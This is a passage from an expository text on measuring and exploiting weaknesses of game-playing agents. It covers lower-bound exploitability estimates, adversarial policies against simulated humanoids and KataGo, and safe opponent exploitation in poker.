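LBR finds almost all of the true value against the agent that always calls, because that agent behaves as LBR assumes. It finds less than two thirds against a random player, since exploiting random play takes planning over several actions. In 2020 the learned method found nearly all of the value against the random player, but only 69% against the agent that always calls. Two versions of the same method can evidently give quite different estimates for the same agent. All the estimates in a row are lower bounds on the same true value, so the largest is the one to use.

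In smaller games, ISMCTS-BR recovered at least 95% of the exact value against random play, and it was about as accurate against rough equilibrium policies from only ten iterations of CFR+. It did much worse against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, winning 1,259 mbb/h. LBR, made to wait until the last two rounds, had won 4,020 from the original. If the reconstruction is faithful, the learned exploiter won less than a third as much as a simple poker heuristic. LBR had won only 522 or 763 without the waiting rule, so its advantage depended on someone knowing to add that rule.

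### Chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues also trained their own versions of AlphaZero and tried to exploit them. In the 2020 version of their work, the chess exploiter beat the agent saved after 50,000 training steps but not those saved after 100,000 or more. Repeated runs gave similar results. They suspect that the exploiter, starting from random settings, never won a game against the better agents and so had nothing to learn from.

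Even with search, the agent could beat the chess engine Stockfish only at level 5, a deliberately weakened setting, and not at any higher level. Stockfish at a higher level would have been a better test opponent than the trained exploiter. A developer who had only the exploiter's results might have concluded that the agent had become robust between 50,000 and 100,000 steps.

In Go, the exploiter learned to beat the agent however much search the agent used, although more search made the exploit take much longer to find. The exploit depended on the scoring rules. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both players passed. By human convention, the players would remove the exploiter's dead stones and the agent would win, but most computer Go software scores the board as it stands, so the exploiter won. The agent's network gave passing a very low probability, so its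 search hardly examined the move, and it wrongly expected passing to win. The agent lost under the rules it had trained on, but the exploit is weak evidence of how well it plays Go by human convention.

In the 2022 experiments, exploiters won about 20% of their games against one Go agent and about 40% against another. A copy of either agent would win half its games against the original, averaged over the two colours. Both exploiters did worse than that, so their win rates put no useful bound on either agent's exploitability and cannot show which agent is harder to exploit.

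The later win rate of around 90% came from changing how the exploiter learned. The agent normally ran 800 simulations, or search passes, per move. Timbers and colleagues first trained the exploiter against the agent running one simulation per move, which is easier to beat. They then continued training it against the agent at 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations.

### The cost of finding an exploit

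In chess or Go, the exploitability of an agent that always plays the same move in the same position can take only a few values, because the agent either has a losing line or doesn't. Almost every agent short of perfect play gets the worst value. Timbers and colleagues therefore proposed also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it wins, which distinguishes a strong but imperfect program from one that always resigns and can be beaten without any training.

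The amount of training needed to find an exploit depends on the method as well as on the agent. The Go exploiter succeeded against the agent at 800 simulations only after practising on weaker versions, although the full-strength agent was the same throughout. The measured amount is therefore an upper limit, since a better method might need less. It also applies only to the first discovery, because an opponent who has seen the winning line can repeat it without any training.

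Researchers can also fix the training budget and compare how much exploiters win from successive versions of an agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) did this with Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker. Each player holds a hidden set of digits, and players take turns either bidding on how often a digit occurs across all hands ("four 2s") or challenging the last bid. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can raise it or let it stand. A bidder who lets it stand wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and loses one unit to each if it wasn't. Solly played a reduced version with three digits per player, each from 1 to 3. It won 54% of 100 three-player hands against former Wall Street players with decades of experience.

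To measure exploitability, Dewey and colleagues trained a separate best responder for each seat, playing against two frozen copies of Solly for a million game steps. The best responders earned about 1.0 unit per round against a copy from early in Solly's training and about 0.25 against later copies. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. A third copy of Solly would earn 0 on average over the seats, so the best responders had still found a weakness in the later copies.

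The drop from 1.0 to 0.25 could mean that the later Solly had fewer weaknesses, or that a million steps was no longer enough to find them. Dewey and colleagues tried a best responder with four times as many units in each layer. It did no better, so network size was probably not the limit. The limit could still have been the length of training or the learning method, which used neither search nor Solly's action probabilities, so the researchers describe the scores as lower bounds.

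### What to report alongside an exploiter's score

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) compared learning methods on two games too large for exact calculation, Battleship on a 5×5 board and a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. For each frozen agent and each seat, they trained ten exploiters from different random seeds for 3,000 steps, a tenth of the longest training run among the agents. They played each exploiter for 100,000 games, took the highest score for each seat and added the two scores. They warn that such figures can be compared only with others obtained on the same training budget.

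Restarts made a large difference. For the least exploitable agent in Goofspiel, the highest scores gave an approximate NashConv of 0.168, while averaging over the ten exploiters gave 0.093. Picking the highest score favors exploiters that were lucky in evaluation, but this effect is small with 100,000 evaluation games. Holeček and Lisý also checked whether each exploiter earned at least as much as the agent earns against itself. If an exploiter earns less, the search failed, and the result is not evidence that the agent is robust. The averaged score failed this check for two of the ten training runs of the least exploitable Goofspiel agent, while the highest scores never failed it.

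An exploiter's starting point can determine whether it learns anything. Timbers and colleagues use a schedule of increasingly strong opponents in Go, and also propose starting the exploiter from a network trained on the agent's games against itself, so that it begins with some knowledge of the game. If an exploiter starts as a strong player and still fails, that is better evidence that the agent is hard to exploit than if it starts from random weights and never wins.

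An exploiter's access to the agent can range from seeing only the moves played to having the agent's action probabilities or internal evaluations. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent for competitive Pokémon battles, in which both players choose their moves simultaneously. The agent computes its move probabilities by solving a small game at each turn. Yu gave a local best responder almost full access to the agent, including these probabilities and the agent's own payoff estimates, but not the move actually drawn.

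Yu tested two versions of the agent, one that solved each turn with counterfactual regret minimization and one that used a form of tree search. They were almost even in direct play, with one winning 51.7% of 2,048 games. The best responder won 49.6% of its games against the regret minimization version and 83.6% against the tree search version. When the regret minimization version always played its most probable move instead of sampling from its move probabilities, the best responder won 77.7%.

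The 49.6% is good evidence that the agent randomizes well. It is much weaker evidence about the agent's judgement of positions, because the best responder used the agent's own payoff estimates and so shared any errors in them. Yu found elsewhere that the agent's network is too optimistic early in the game, which is one such error. An exploiter with full access to the agent can therefore still miss a weakness if it relies on the agent's evaluations to find it.

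A report should state how much search each side used. A win against an agent that runs one simulation per move is weak evidence about the same agent with 800. In Timbers and colleagues' Go experiments, the exploiter's search modelled the agent by its policy network alone, because running the agent's full search for every simulated reply would have been too slow. The exploiter therefore planned against a weaker opponent than the one it faced, and it might have found more weaknesses with a more accurate model.

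## Training an exploiter against a fixed agent

An exploiter learns by playing many games against one frozen agent, its victim, whose moves become part of the environment. If the game is in state $s$ and the exploiter takes action $a$, the next state is

$$s' \sim T(s, a, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $T$ stands for the rules of the game and $\pi_v$ for the victim's policy. The exploiter needs no formula for either, since it can learn from the results of its games. Because its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, a badly designed exploiter makes the victim look safer than it is.

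### Simulated humanoids

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked neural networks that controlled simulated humanoid robots. Another team had trained the networks by self-play against random older versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The blocker started from random weights and received a reward only at the end of each game. It could observe the runner's actions but had no access to the runner's network.

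The original blocker won 47% of its games against this runner. The new one won 86%. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false reading of the blocker's position. The blinded runner beat the new blocker in 99% of games, although it lost to the original blocker in 78%, up from 47%. The new blocker was therefore winning by affecting what the runner observed. Unusual behavior alone did not explain the result, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of its games.

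The attack was weaker in sumo, where a player who falls loses at once. The exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the exploiter won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, fewer than ordinary opponents won. The exploiter did even worse when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the opponent's body makes up more of what they observe (24 numbers for a humanoid, 15 for the four-legged robot). A four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

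Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the original one. Training against both blockers mostly avoided this. Gleave and colleagues then trained a fresh exploiter against each retrained runner. The new exploiters won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

The method suits zero-sum games, where hurting the victim and playing well are the same thing. In a game with shared interests, an exploiter can succeed by lowering everyone's reward. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a coin-collecting game in which a plain exploiter learned to collect no coins, which left every victim with a reward of zero. The paper's own method, designed to avoid such sabotage, found an opponent with which one victim earned only 4.6, compared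 with 240 when it played a copy of itself. The victim did badly because it depended on both players circling each other clockwise.

### Setting up an attack on KataGo

The humanoids were not especially strong players, and they chose actions without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues asked whether the same approach would work against a player as strong as KataGo, which uses search.

They gave their exploiter, which they call the adversary, somewhat more access than Gleave and colleagues gave theirs. It could run KataGo's network on any position and see the move probabilities, but not the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access, and KataGo is free to download.

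The adversary started from random weights and had a network of 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo version. Wang and colleagues expected a random start to favour finding weaknesses over learning ordinary strong play. But a random player loses almost every game, which is probably why Timbers and colleagues' exploiter failed in chess. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns to predict details such as which player will own each point of the board at the end, and it can learn these even from lost games.

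Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by a method they call victim-play, in which it plays against KataGo and learns only from the positions where it was its turn to move. Learning from both players' positions, as in self-play, would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Like Timbers and colleagues' exploiter, the adversary searched with the victim's own network supplying the victim's replies. Suppose the adversary can play a solid move that wins 30% of the time, or set a trap. KataGo's network falls into the trap 90% of the time, after which the adversary wins 95% of games. If KataGo answers correctly, the adversary wins 5%. A search that expects the best answer values the trap at about 5% and plays the solid move. The adversary's search, which Wang and colleagues call the sampling form or A-MCTS-S, values the trap at

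$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 86\%,$$

so the adversary sets it. When averaging the results below a move, this search leaves out unfinished positions where KataGo is to move, presumably because the adversary's network never trains on them.

The sampling form is exact only if KataGo plays without search. If search let KataGo find the correct answer 80% of the time, the trap would be worth 23%, and the solid move would be better. The recursive form, A-MCTS-R, handles this by running KataGo's full search at each KataGo turn in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, this takes about 2.5 million network evaluations per move, so Wang and colleagues trained with the sampling form.

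In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The recursive form of its search found the right move in all five once it simulated KataGo with enough visits, which ranged from 10 to 100,000. Even a rough model of the victim's search can therefore help.

Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries against opponents that grew stronger during training. The curriculum for the more successful one had 28 stages. The first 11 used successive versions of KataGo, from an early one to the strongest, all playing without search. The other 17 used the strongest version with search, roughly doubling its visits at each stage, from 2 to 131,072. The adversary moved up when it won more than half its games, or 75% once KataGo was searching.

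It is hard to know when to stop training an exploiter because progress is uneven. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary won more than 95% of its games against KataGo without search after 200 million training steps, but needed another 300 million before it reliably beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. A team that stopped after 400 million steps might have concluded that search makes KataGo safe. Training for too long can also hurt. One adversary's win rate against an older version of KataGo fell from above 90% to around 22% as it specialized in the newest version. Wang and colleagues saved copies of their adversary throughout training and evaluated the strongest one.

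### The pass-adversary

The first adversary trained only against versions of KataGo that played without search. It beat the strongest of them in 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. Under the scoring rules used in most computer Go, players get a point for each of their stones and for each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. An empty region that touches both colours scores for neither player. The adversary takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters a few stones there. It then passes, KataGo passes too, and the game ends. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's territory doesn't score, so the adversary wins with its corner.

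KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% and its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points, but it was one pass away from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues think the estimates fail because such positions are so unlike those in KataGo's self-play.

Gleave, McLean and colleagues acknowledge that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, because KataGo would have won by human convention. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo trained more often under these rules than under any other set, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. So KataGo did lose the game it had learned. But the exploit was mostly about when to pass, like the one that Timbers and colleagues' exploiter found in their own Go program. It was also so simple that a script placing stones at random as near the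 edge as possible won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. The pass-adversary's win rate dropped to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and the exploit stopped working at 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues blocked the exploit with a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory it can never lose. The patched version plays almost as well as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, and it beat the pass-adversary in all 1,000 of their games.

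The patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called a seki, two opposing groups are locked together and whoever moves first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the patch forbids it. One adversary learned to set up seki repeatedly, although it lost to the unpatched KataGo. Unlike the others, it had started from the weights of an early KataGo version, so the starting point can affect which weakness training finds.

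### The cyclic adversary

Repeating the attack against the patched program, starting from random weights and using the full 28-stage curriculum, produced a different exploit, which takes a few rules of Go to explain. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. A group is safe if the opponent can never capture it.

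A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a large ring. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which decides the game because the ring is so large.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began placing the small group at move 20 and encircling the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In these games, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

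The adversary used 600 visits per move in every match below.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The 97.3% win rate against the unpatched program rules out the patch as the cause of the losses. The win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. Even at the low end, KataGo loses often at a setting that takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

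Training the adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, 14% of a conservative estimate of KataGo's training compute. Most of that went to KataGo's own search, since the adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. A copy of the adversary saved after using 7.6% as much compute as KataGo's training already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten games that an earlier adversary had won and found the last position in each where KataGo still had a winning move. At 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. At 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. The final adversary had trained against more search, and its traps took more moves to play out. When KataGo played at high search, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 at lower search. In five positions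 from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation for the misjudgement. KataGo's convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time, so it could count the liberties of a long group by adding them up along the chain of stones. If the chain forms a ring, the running count comes back to where it started. The network cannot detect this, so it would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

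Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself matters. When they broke the ring by changing one or two stones, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently, even though the liberties, the safety of each group and the best moves stayed the same. This fits Wu's explanation but does not show that the network counts liberties twice. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer is also vulnerable. Transformers can relate distant points of the board directly, so a limit on passing information between neighbours cannot be the whole explanation. Large rings are also very rare in normal play, so any network has few examples from which to learn to judge them.

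### Ruling out plain strength

Beating KataGo does not by itself show that an opponent has found a weakness, because a better Go player would beat it too. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked the adversary's training compute and search, to check that it was not winning just by training or searching for longer than KataGo. They also relied on the fact that the adversary loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats, so it must be winning through something specific to KataGo.

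A Go novice on the team beat both adversaries, playing each colour once against each. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a beginner. It was at some disadvantage there because its search assumed that human opponents would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, since the adversary did not even transfer well between versions of KataGo.

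The claim that KataGo at 4,096 visits beats the best professionals rests on less direct evidence. Wang and colleagues inferred it from a chain of results starting with ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. This inference assumes that strength is transitive among strong players. The cycle doesn't depend on that assumption, because no one doubts that KataGo beats novices.

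### Other Go programs and human players

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary on two other strong programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but a human beginner would expect to win none, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

Kellin Pelrine, a team member whom the Financial Times described as one level below the top amateur rank, did much better. After studying the adversary's games, he learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on the same server, which had no connection to the team. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at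 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and Sai.

The difference between Pelrine's results and the adversary's suggests that these programs share the weakness, but that the adversary's way of reaching it depends on how KataGo tends to play. A low win rate for a transferred exploiter is therefore poor evidence that the new victim is safe. An attacker also doesn't need access to the program under attack if a similar one is available to practise on.

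### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

The attack on KataGo is hard to reconcile with Czarnecki and colleagues' prediction that cycles shrink as players get stronger. They argue that players of middling strength have many styles, each of which does well against some styles and badly against others, but that differences in style matter little among the strongest players.

They tested this on nine games. For most of them, they generated about 1,000 agents by running standard search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They then calculated the equilibrium of a game in which each player picks one of these agents to play for them. The agents used in the equilibrium form the top group. Removing them and repeating the calculation gives the next group, and so on. A large group means that many agents are needed to cover one another's weaknesses.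 The groups were largest at middling strength and small at the top. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform.

The result depends on which agents are in the pool. If the pool contains only KataGo, an amateur and the cyclic adversary, the equilibrium must mix all three, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the method puts a beginner-level player in the same group as a superhuman one. None of the search programs that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled had trained to beat a particular opponent, and people on a game platform seldom do so either. The study also used a 3×3 board for Go, and the cyclic adversary never won on boards smaller than 12×12, where it didn't form its rings.

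The evidence therefore supports the prediction for players who are trying to play well in general. Czarnecki and colleagues warned that cycles could affect learning algorithms more than humans. An algorithm trained only to beat certain opponents may learn a very weak strategy that happens to beat them, and the cyclic adversary fits this description.

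## Exploiting an opponent in poker without becoming exploitable

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo but loses to beginners. The researchers who trained it only wanted to find a weakness, so this didn't bother them. A poker player has to worry about such losses, because the next opponent may play differently and the current one may adapt. A best response can then lose badly, while equilibrium play is safe but gives up some of the possible profit.

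### One pot-sized bet

Suppose the opponent bets the size of the pot on the river, the last betting round, and the player holds a hand that beats only bluffs. Count the pot before the bet as 1. Folding earns 0. Calling wins 2 (the pot and the bet) against a bluff and loses 1 against a strong hand. If a share $b$ of the opponent's bets are bluffs, each call earns on average

$$2b - (1 - b) = 3b - 1.$$

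In equilibrium the player calls half the time. A bluff is then equally likely to win 1 or lose 1, so the opponent gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

If half the opponent's bets are bluffs, always calling earns 0.5 per bet faced, and equilibrium calling earns 0.25. If that opponent stops bluffing, always calling loses 1 per bet and equilibrium calling loses 0.5.

Calling at the equilibrium frequency still earns the value of the game in both cases, because an opponent who never bluffs also bets less often and gives up the pot with weak hands. Suppose the opponent has a strong hand half the time and a weak hand otherwise, and always bets the strong hands. The table gives the player's average earnings per hand, including hands where the opponent checks.

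| Player's reply to a bet | Opponent bluffs with every weak hand | Opponent bluffs with half of them | Opponent never bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Call half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always fold | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The game value is 0.25, and a player who calls half the time earns exactly that however often the opponent bluffs. Always calling can earn up to 0.25 more or 0.25 less than that. Calling three quarters of the time halves both the possible gain and the possible loss, so in this game, increasing the possible gain increases the worst-case loss by the same amount.

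*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) derives the same kind of limit for matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. A player who gives weight $\lambda$ to a belief about the opponent, and plays the equilibrium otherwise, falls $1-\lambda$ short of the best possible result when the belief is right and $1+\lambda$ short when it is as wrong as possible. No strategy can reduce one shortfall without increasing the other. The tradeoff is better in poker as a whole, because a player can depart from equilibrium in many places and some departures win a lot for little extra risk.

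### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, first measured how badly a best response to one opponent does against others. They observed seven limit hold'em programs, typically for five million hands each, playing against an opponent that called and raised at random, which led the programs into many different situations. They built a model of each program from how often it took each action, then computed a best response to each model in an abstract version of the game.

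The program A60 was so weak that the best response to it won 2,170 mbb/h, almost three times as much as it would have won if A60 had folded every hand. That best response lost to all seven other programs in the test, by 305 to 701 mbb/h. CFR5, an approximate equilibrium program, beat A60 by only 93 mbb/h but didn't lose to any program in the test.

Their remedy, the restricted Nash response, is to solve a modified game. At the start of each hand, the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and may play anything with probability $1-p$. The player doesn't know which case applies. If $\hat\sigma$ is the model, the player's policy $\sigma$ maximizes

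$$p\, u(\sigma, \hat\sigma) + (1-p) \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau),$$

where the minimum is the player's payoff against a best responder. Setting $p$ to 0 gives an equilibrium policy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model.

In the pot-sized bet example, with a model that bluffs with every weak hand, the solution is to call half the time if $p$ is below 1/2 and always if it is above. Hold'em has so many decisions that the solution changes much more gradually, and each value of $p$ gives a different compromise.

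A restricted Nash response also wins at least as much from the model as any policy that is no more exploitable. A policy that won more from the model and lost no more to a best responder would score higher on the weighted sum above, but the restricted response already has the highest possible score. In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed searching directly for the most profitable policy within a limit on exploitability, but the computation was feasible only in games like rock-paper-scissors. Computing a restricted Nash response took less than a day on one processor, because the usual equilibrium-finding methods can solve the modified game.

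Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ separately for each opponent so that the response would be exploitable for about 100 mbb/h. The table shows, in mbb/h, how much each response won against the program it targeted and how much it won on average against all eight programs.

| Target | Best response | Restricted response | CFR5 (equilibrium) | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
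| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 54 |

CFR5 averaged 56, so the restricted responses did about as well as equilibrium play against the whole field and much better against their targets. They were also less sensitive than best responses to small errors in the opponent model. S1239 and S1399 came from the same solver and abstract game, and differed only in how long the solver had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response built for S1239. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response built for S1239.

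The limit of 100 mbb/h applies only in the abstract game. Programs from the same period that played equilibria computed in abstract games turned out to be exploitable for hundreds of mbb/h in real hold'em, so the worst-case loss of these responses in the real game was probably much higher than 100 mbb/h.

A player seldom knows in advance which program it will face. Johanson and colleagues therefore built an agent that chose among four ready-made responses during a 1,000-hand match, favouring those that had earned the most so far. They tested it against two independently developed competition programs, BluffBot and Monash. When the agent chose among restricted responses, it won more from these programs than an equilibrium player did, but it did poorly when it chose among best responses. The restricted responses evidently exploited some weaknesses that poker programs of the time had in common.

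### Trusting the model only where there is data

The guarantee about restricted responses covers winnings against the model, which may differ from the opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested this on a slightly too aggressive program that could lose at most 28 mbb/h to any response in the same abstract game. With a model built from a million hands, raising $p$ kept increasing winnings against the model but reduced winnings against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising $p$ made the response both more exploitable and less profitable.

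Much of the trouble came from situations that the researchers had never seen the program face. The model still needed some action in those situations, so Johanson and Bowling made it always call, and the response then exploited a habit that the program didn't have. These gaps also made records of the program playing against itself useless, because the program avoided large parts of the game.

Their data-biased response replaces the single $p$ with a separate probability for each information state. One version sets it to

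$$P_{\text{conf}} = P_{\max} \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{n}{10},\, 1\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of times the opponent has acted in that information state. With $P_{\max} = 0.9$ and four observations, the opponent in the modified game must follow the model 36% of the time there. With no observations, the opponent is entirely free, so the solver prepares for the worst and no invented habit enters the calculation.

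Trusting the model fully after a single observation still led to overfitting. Requiring ten observations, or raising the probability gradually as above, prevented overfitting even with $P_{\max}$ set to 1. With 100 or 1,000 hands of data, the response gained very little, but it was only slightly more exploitable than equilibrium play as long as $P_{\max}$ was below 1. Records of the program playing itself also became usable, although hands against a random opponent still gave better results.

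### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A data-biased response still risks losing in return for its expected profit. An opponent can take advantage of that risk by deliberately playing badly for a while and then changing strategy. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), an earlier paper had conjectured that no player could exploit opponents without risking the game value. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that a player sometimes can, by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. They call these mistakes gifts.

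An opponent who makes a pot-sized bet with a strong hand against equilibrium calling wins 1 half the time and 2 half the time, or 1.5 on average. Checking wins only the pot of 1, so an opponent who checks a strong hand gives away 0.5. The player can then always call for two hands, giving up at most 0.25 per hand on average, and still expect at least the game value over the whole match.

Bluffing too often is not a gift, because a weak hand earns the opponent 0 on average against equilibrium calling, whether the opponent bluffs or checks. A player who risks only gifts to stay safe would therefore go on calling half the time against an opponent who bluffs constantly, and would miss the extra 0.25 a hand. In rock-paper-scissors, every action earns 0 against the uniform policy, so there are no gifts and safe exploitation is impossible.

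Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, relax the rule by letting their agent be exploitable at any time, but never by more than a fixed budget per hand. The agent starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a frequency as a mistake only when a confidence interval puts it more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then computes data-biased responses at several values of $p$, calculates the exact exploitability of each one before playing it, and discards any that exceed the budget.

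They tested this in Leduc poker against 24 flawed opponents for 800 hands each, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Gains are in chips per hand above the game value, averaged over the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice each hand between equilibrium and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Data-biased response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
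| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Choosing at random between equilibrium and a best response is a poor compromise because the best response is an extreme policy, even when the opponent model is close to equilibrium. A player who uses it half the time can still be up to half as exploitable as one who always uses it. The fixed data-biased response did nearly as well as Li and Huang's agent and happened to stay within the budget. But at $p = 0.7$ it exceeded the budget by 65%, and the method has no check that would have revealed this to its user.

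Li and Huang also built an opponent that shows a weakness at first and then switches to the best response to the agent's strategy. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the same system without the budget lost 1.25.

The agent is slow to start exploiting an opponent whose mistakes are small and spread over the whole game. Of twelve such opponents, it had begun to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. The method also needs an exact exploitability calculation for every candidate policy, which takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc poker but is infeasible in no-limit hold'em. Local best response or a trained exploiter cannot replace this calculation, because they give only a lower bound on exploitability, so a policy far over the exploitability budget might be accepted.

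### What competitions rewarded

How much risk a program should take also depends on how a competition ranks programs. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked them by total winnings in one event. In the other, it repeatedly eliminated the program with the lowest winnings and recalculated the results among those left, until one remained.

Johanson and Bowling note that programs that lost to some of their opponents had won the total-winnings event in the two previous years because they took so much from the weakest entrants. The 2007 results for restricted responses show why total-winnings and elimination rules can rank programs differently. The restricted response to A60 lost to four of the eight programs but averaged 78 mbb/h, compared with 56 for CFR5, so it would rank higher on total winnings. If an elimination rule removed A60, the same response would average about 7 mbb/h against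 the remaining programs, and CFR5 would average about 51.

Elimination therefore favours programs that do well against other strong programs, but it doesn't select for low exploitability. Rockhopper won the 2010 elimination event although both Hyperborean programs were less exploitable.

### Libratus and its nightly repairs

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four professionals over 20 days and won by 147 mbb/h. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm (2017), had decided, "to a first approximation", not to exploit opponents, because doing so would make the program exploitable. Instead, they used the professionals' play to find weaknesses in Libratus.

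Before the match, Libratus had computed a policy for an abstract game with a limited number of bet sizes. If an opponent bet $101, the program could treat it as $100 with little error. Treating $150 as either $100 or $200 would be a larger error, and an opponent who discovered this could exploit it by repeatedly betting such amounts. On the last two betting rounds, Libratus instead re-solved the rest of the hand with the opponent's exact bet included, much as DeepStack does. In smaller poker games, where Brown and Sandholm could compute exploitability exactly, re-solving reduced exploitability by more than a factor of ten compared with rounding. On the first two rounds, Libratus usually still rounded.

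Each night, the program picked several first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in its abstraction. It computed an equilibrium reply to each, and by morning its policy included the replies that had converged well enough. Brown and Sandholm point out that these replies work against every opponent because they don't depend on who makes the bet. A policy aimed at the professionals' habits would have had to change whenever those habits did.

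Some of Libratus's repairs involved opponent modelling. They assumed that the opponent always used the new bet size, which is riskier, and Libratus applied them only if the opponent bet that size most of the time.

The professionals also determined which gaps Libratus closed, so a bet size that nobody tried often stayed in the rounded part of the policy. The margin of 147 mbb/h is for the whole program, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the repairs. Brown and Sandholm report match results for the full game, and one of their own tests shows how these can mislead. When they removed low-probability actions from the precomputed policy, its result against an earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, went from a loss of 8 mbb/h to a win of 18, although the difference was within the margin of error. They note that the same change makes a program more predictable and so more exploitable.

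### AlphaExploitem

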